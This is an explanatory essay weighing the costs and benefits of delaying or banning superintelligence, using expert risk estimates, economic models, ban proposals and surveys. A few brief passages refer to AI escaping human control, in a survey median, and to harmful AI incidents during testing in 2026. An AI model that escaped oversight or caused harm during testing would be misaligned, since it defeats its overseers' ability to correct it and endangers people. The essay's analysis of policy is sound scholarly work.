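Researchers argue mostly about p, but a high p alone doesn't justify a delay. If the risk is 50% and would still be 50% after a delay, the government gives up D without making anyone safer. A delay that would cut the risk from 2% to 1% may be well worthwhile. A permanent ban, if it held, would bring q close to zero even if researchers learned nothing, but D would then include everything people could have gained from superintelligence.

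Both probabilities should cover catastrophes of every kind. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology. A delay that makes AI safer could therefore leave people exposed to those other dangers for longer.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If superintelligence would end all of those deaths on the day it arrived, an assumption that strongly favours speed, a year's delay would mean about 62 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than that in expectation if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. For anyone who also cares about future generations, a smaller cut would justify the delay.

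### Pooling estimates that differ 200-fold

Suppose one expert puts p at 0.1% and another at 20%, and both expect a delay to cut the risk by a quarter. A government that wants a single figure could take the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean) or the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two estimates. The last column uses the example about deaths.

| Method | Pooled p | Justified cost of the delay | Longest delay worth that cost |
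|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 2.5% of L | 3.3 years |
| Geometric mean | 1.4% | 0.35% of L | 5.6 months |

The choice of method changes the acceptable cost sevenfold, although the experts and their evidence are the same.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody can tell which, since an even chance of 0.1% or 20% averages to about 10%. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) similarly pooled forecasts of AGI's arrival by repeatedly picking a respondent at random and drawing a year from that person's forecast. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same number and tend to be wrong by some factor, as people often are with rare events.

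The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the more worried expert's estimate, while the geometric mean is sensitive to very low estimates. If the sceptic's estimate fell from 0.1% to one in a million, the geometric mean would drop from 1.4% to 0.045%. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates were.

The methods also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose a test result multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. If the two experts update first and the government then takes the arithmetic mean, the answer is 36%. If the government averages first and then updates, the answer is 53%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 14% in either order, which some people consider an advantage. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the result should increase trust in the expert who had expected it, and that this extra trust accounts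 for the difference between 36% and 53%.

A pooled p can also hide the disagreement that matters most, which is about how much a delay would reduce the risk. Suppose the worried expert thinks alignment is too hard for a delay to help at all, while the sceptic thinks a delay would halve a tiny risk. Their estimates of p − q are then zero and 0.05 percentage points. The average is 0.025 points, a hundredth of the 2.5 points calculated above. It would be better to ask each expert how much a particular delay would change the risk, and pool those answers.

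### Whether a delay would lower the risk

Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built an economic model around this unknown, in which a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. Danger comes both from operating a powerful model and from each step up to a more powerful one. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, so people live alongside dangerous models for longer, and the steps are no safer unless researchers learn something in the meantime. A slowdown without enough safety research could therefore make q higher than p.

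Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the project's worked example, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost all mental work in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to keep the risk to roughly 1% a month and to delay development by no more than a year, about the time a rival would need to catch up.

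Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months for all of them. The schedule allows 30 months, so no policy could keep both promises if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

One policy that can keep them is to devote all computing power to safety first and then repeat the original path of development. The company's computing power quadruples every year, so repeating that path after a year takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can keep improving safety. At the lowest productivity for which this works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

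The 8% is based on one group's judgments and shouldn't be read as a forecast. The more useful result is that the value of a delay depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Leike and Yudkowsky could agree on today's risk and still disagree about a one-year delay, because Leike expects alignment research to progress much faster than Yudkowsky does. Researchers have been surveyed far more often about the size of the danger than about how quickly extra time would reduce it.

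### Waiting for evidence before an irreversible step

Waiting can also be valuable because of what people learn, even if the technology gets no safer. For example, a technology might have an 80% chance of being safe and worth 100 units, and a 20% chance of doing 300 units of irreversible harm. Building it now is worth 20 units on average (80 − 60), which is better than never building it. If a year's wait would reduce the benefit by a tenth but reveal whether the technology is safe, waiting and then building it only if it is safe would be worth 72 units on average (80% of 90). If the year revealed nothing, building it after the wait would be worth 12 units (72 − 60), less than building it now.

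Expert disagreement is therefore a reason to wait only if waiting is likely to resolve it. The evidence from the adversarial collaboration described earlier is discouraging, since answering one of the best questions participants found would narrow the gap between the two sides by only about 5%.

Some evidence comes with time, and some comes only from building or using the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In the model, a company develops a technology it can't reverse, and it may know more than its regulator and care less about harm to others. The best protection against the worst case in this model is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology can advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator would still want to follow this rule later, so it doesn't depend on promises that a future government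 might break.

Such a limit fits Amodei's complaint that a pause in 2023 would have left researchers studying models too weak to learn much from. But the theoretical model has only one company and one regulator who can enforce the cap, and the hardest problems in AI policy come from having several companies and several regulators.

Irreversibility is also the best argument for the precautionary principle. The standard objection is that the principle can rule out every option, because delay carries serious risks too. In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since ageing and disease will otherwise kill everyone now alive.

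Defenders can limit the principle to irreversible harms. This favours caution, because a government can end a delay but can't undo extinction. However, deaths during a delay are also irreversible, and Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. The principle can help decide who should bear the burden of proof, but a government still has to estimate how much a delay would help.

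### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies how much existential risk would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

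A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption (10% divided by 1%). How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the stopping point falls to five times annual consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never start using AI.

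Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth (%) | Infinite consumption at once (%) | 10% growth and half the death rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35 | 93 | 57 |
| Faster | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29.0 |
| Faster still | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can't raise well-being past a certain limit. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people are then accepting one risk of death to reduce another.

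Expert disagreement about the risk affects the decision only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of these limits. A risk of 1.4%, the geometric mean in the earlier example, is low enough to accept in every case in the table. A risk of 10%, the arithmetic mean, is too high in the lower rows unless AI also halves the death rate. If it does, both figures are acceptable and the choice of mean doesn't affect the decision. People who disagree about AI policy may therefore disagree more about how much AI will improve medicine than about alignment.

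Giving more weight to future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%. This is partly because longer lives mean a larger population, and Jones counts every extra person as a gain. Many people would reject that way of counting. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and notes that many people's instincts differ.

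The model offers a choice between accepting AI and refusing it, and Jones acknowledges that delay might be better if the risk would fall in the meantime. A later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025), starts from the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the paper's scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. The case for spending, like the case for delay, depends on how much the risk would fall.

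### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest calculation, people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it, if it kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

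He then assumes the risk falls each year as safety research progresses and calculates the delay that gives people alive today the longest lives on average.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
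| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The first row illustrates the decision rule. If research makes no progress, waiting is pointless even at a 95% risk. When Bostrom discounts later years of life by 3% a year, never launching is the best choice if research makes no progress and the risk is 50% or more, but a moderate delay is still pointless.

The short delays depend heavily on Bostrom's assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives people 40 more years on average. The world's actual death rate is about 0.76%, because most people are not old. Using the actual rate in his formula raises the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from 8 months to about 11 years. The right figure lies between the two, since today's population would age during the wait, but the correction greatly weakens the case for hurrying.

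Even people who agreed on all the probabilities would prefer different launch dates, depending on their age and circumstances. Someone who is old or seriously ill has less time to wait for a safer launch, and someone who is poor or miserable has less to lose. Bostrom's paper leaves future generations out of its calculation, and he says the calculation doesn't imply any particular policy. In his blog post *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still classes the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

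Bostrom thinks the best time to pause may be after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it fully, because researchers could then study the actual system. The best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years, depending on the starting risk and the pace of safety research. The plan assumes that the system does little harm while people study it. The incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing, which counts against that assumption.

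### Consensus as a condition for lifting a ban

A petition such as the *Statement on Superintelligence* can leave "broad scientific consensus" undefined, but a law that made it a condition for lifting a ban would have to specify whom to ask, what to ask them and how many must agree.

The choice of experts could almost decide the result. If "safe" meant a risk below 5%, then judging by their estimates, at most 42% of respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey would have called advanced AI safe, and none of the 59 safety leaders surveyed in 2026 would have. Frontier company employees might be more willing to call it safe, but many own shares that would gain value if the ban ended.

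The share of votes required matters just as much. Suppose a panel has 40 members, like the UN's scientific panel, and each independently has a 95% chance of recognising that a safe method is safe. The chance that all 40 will do so is only 13%, but at least 30 almost certainly will. A lower threshold also makes it easier to approve an unsafe method. If each member has a 60% chance of being persuaded to approve one, at least 30 will do so about 4% of the time, and a simple majority usually will. That 4% would be higher if members tended to make the same mistakes.

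A 30-vote threshold would let any 11 panel members keep the ban, including people who think nobody should ever build superintelligence. But if development stayed legal until the panel agreed that it was dangerous, the same threshold would let 11 optimists block a ban. Either rule gives a small group a veto, and the legal default determines which group. Researchers would also have a reason to exaggerate once their answers had legal force.

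The most detailed proposal for a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Its possible conditions for lifting the ban include "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to carry on the work. The proposal leaves the exact conditions open.

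A track record is easier to check than a consensus, but it would come from systems weaker than superintelligence. Anyone who thinks such evidence can't establish that a superintelligence would be safe could withhold agreement forever. Lawmakers could avoid this by loosening the limit one step at a time, based on a narrower question such as whether developers can safely train a model three times the size of the last one. Scientists could plausibly reach consensus on that, because each answer would soon be tested. But a series of reasonable small steps could still end in a system nobody can control.

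### Designs for a ban, a slowdown and resilience

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10^22. The prohibition would start below today's frontier, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Limiting computation also avoids having to define AGI, which some people think already exists.

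They would also restrict research, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year. After five years of unrestricted research, a developer could match what now takes 10^24 operations with about 4 × 10^21, too few for the run even to be monitored. The halt could last decades, but existing AI would stay in use, as would narrow systems such as those for self-driving cars.

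The AI Futures Project wants AI development to continue slowly enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Under its plan, the United States and China would verify each other's slowdown while companies in several countries advanced gradually. The companies would disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their safety work.

The project has also suggested ways to slow a company down. One is to reserve at least 70% of its computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another is to cap the existential risk from each company at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that ran at that cap for ten years would create a total risk of about 70%, so the cap could be acceptable only for a short period.

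| Proposal | What it would hold back | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Alignment methods have a proven record and experts agree that they work |
| AI Futures Project | Fast or secret progress | Superintelligence arrives in about 2040 |
| Bostrom | Full deployment of AGI | Months or a few years after developers build it |
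| Narayanan and Kapoor | Nothing solely because of extinction estimates | No date, since society keeps adapting |

Scher and colleagues argue against Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience because attacking with some technologies, such as biological weapons, may be much cheaper than defending against them. Even where defence eventually wins, AI that can attack computer networks may arrive before people have secured them. That is a good argument against relying on resilience alone. But defences would also be useful during a slowdown, and governments could build them without waiting for a treaty, which Scher and colleagues admit currently has too little political support.

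### Rivalry, surveillance and lost benefits

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped alone. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of verified pauses, also gives 12 months, but mainly because a 12-month catch-up time is one of its inputs. A country that stopped alone for longer than that could lose its lead without lowering the risk to the world, and could raise that risk if the new leader were less careful.

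Supporters of a treaty reply that a superintelligence nobody controls would threaten China as much as the United States, so both governments have a reason to agree. The risk of being overtaken remains a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but it is a weaker objection to a short one, because a country several months ahead could use some of that time on safety and still be ahead. A treaty also has to survive cheating, and Bostrom warns that an accusation of cheating could itself cause a conflict.

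Another concern about slowing down is how to enforce it. On a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

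Enforcing a slowdown looks easier while frontier training still needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 leading chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. This would affect universities and small companies but not home computers. Monitoring researchers would be more intrusive, because it would involve interviews, informants and intelligence work on thousands or tens of thousands of people.

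Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that an unregulated race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Hodak's objection would become stronger if research continued, because ordinary computers might eventually be powerful enough to need monitoring. That gives people who fear surveillance a reason to prefer early limits on a few data centres to later limits on everyone, although early limits would come with restrictions on research.

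The remaining objection is that a pause would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks would let companies keep selling access to existing models and would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He added that, apart from Google, the frontier companies put few people on healthcare. His exemptions would preserve some of the medical benefits but not the cures that only a much more capable AI could find. How much would be lost in a pause therefore depends on another disputed forecast about how much medical progress requires superintelligence.

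### What security experts and the public would accept

People who agree on the risk can still differ over how much of it to tolerate. Between April and July 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked 111 American national security practitioners about both. They defined a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths, and 61% of respondents put the chance that AI would cause one by 2050 at or above the highest level they thought society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership.

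The 61% comes from the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, or 31% of all respondents. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates could have been slightly below their limits. The team recruited through professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey, so the result is weak evidence of what most national security experts think. It does show that some people with long experience in government are concerned, since 87% of respondents had worked in government.

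The respondents disagreed widely about the acceptable level of risk. 35% set it below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too unsure to choose. A risk above someone's limit also doesn't show that slowing down would bring it below that limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a summary of the survey, also states that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave. The summary mistakenly presents a probability as a share of people, which is the reverse of the mistake in the LEAP announcement.

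In a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. The question didn't mention extinction or a ban, and people may want slower progress because they fear for their jobs. The poll still suggests that a ban would be hard to lift soon if ending it required strong public support. Many people also distrust those who would run a slowdown. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said that neither could be trusted to do a good job.
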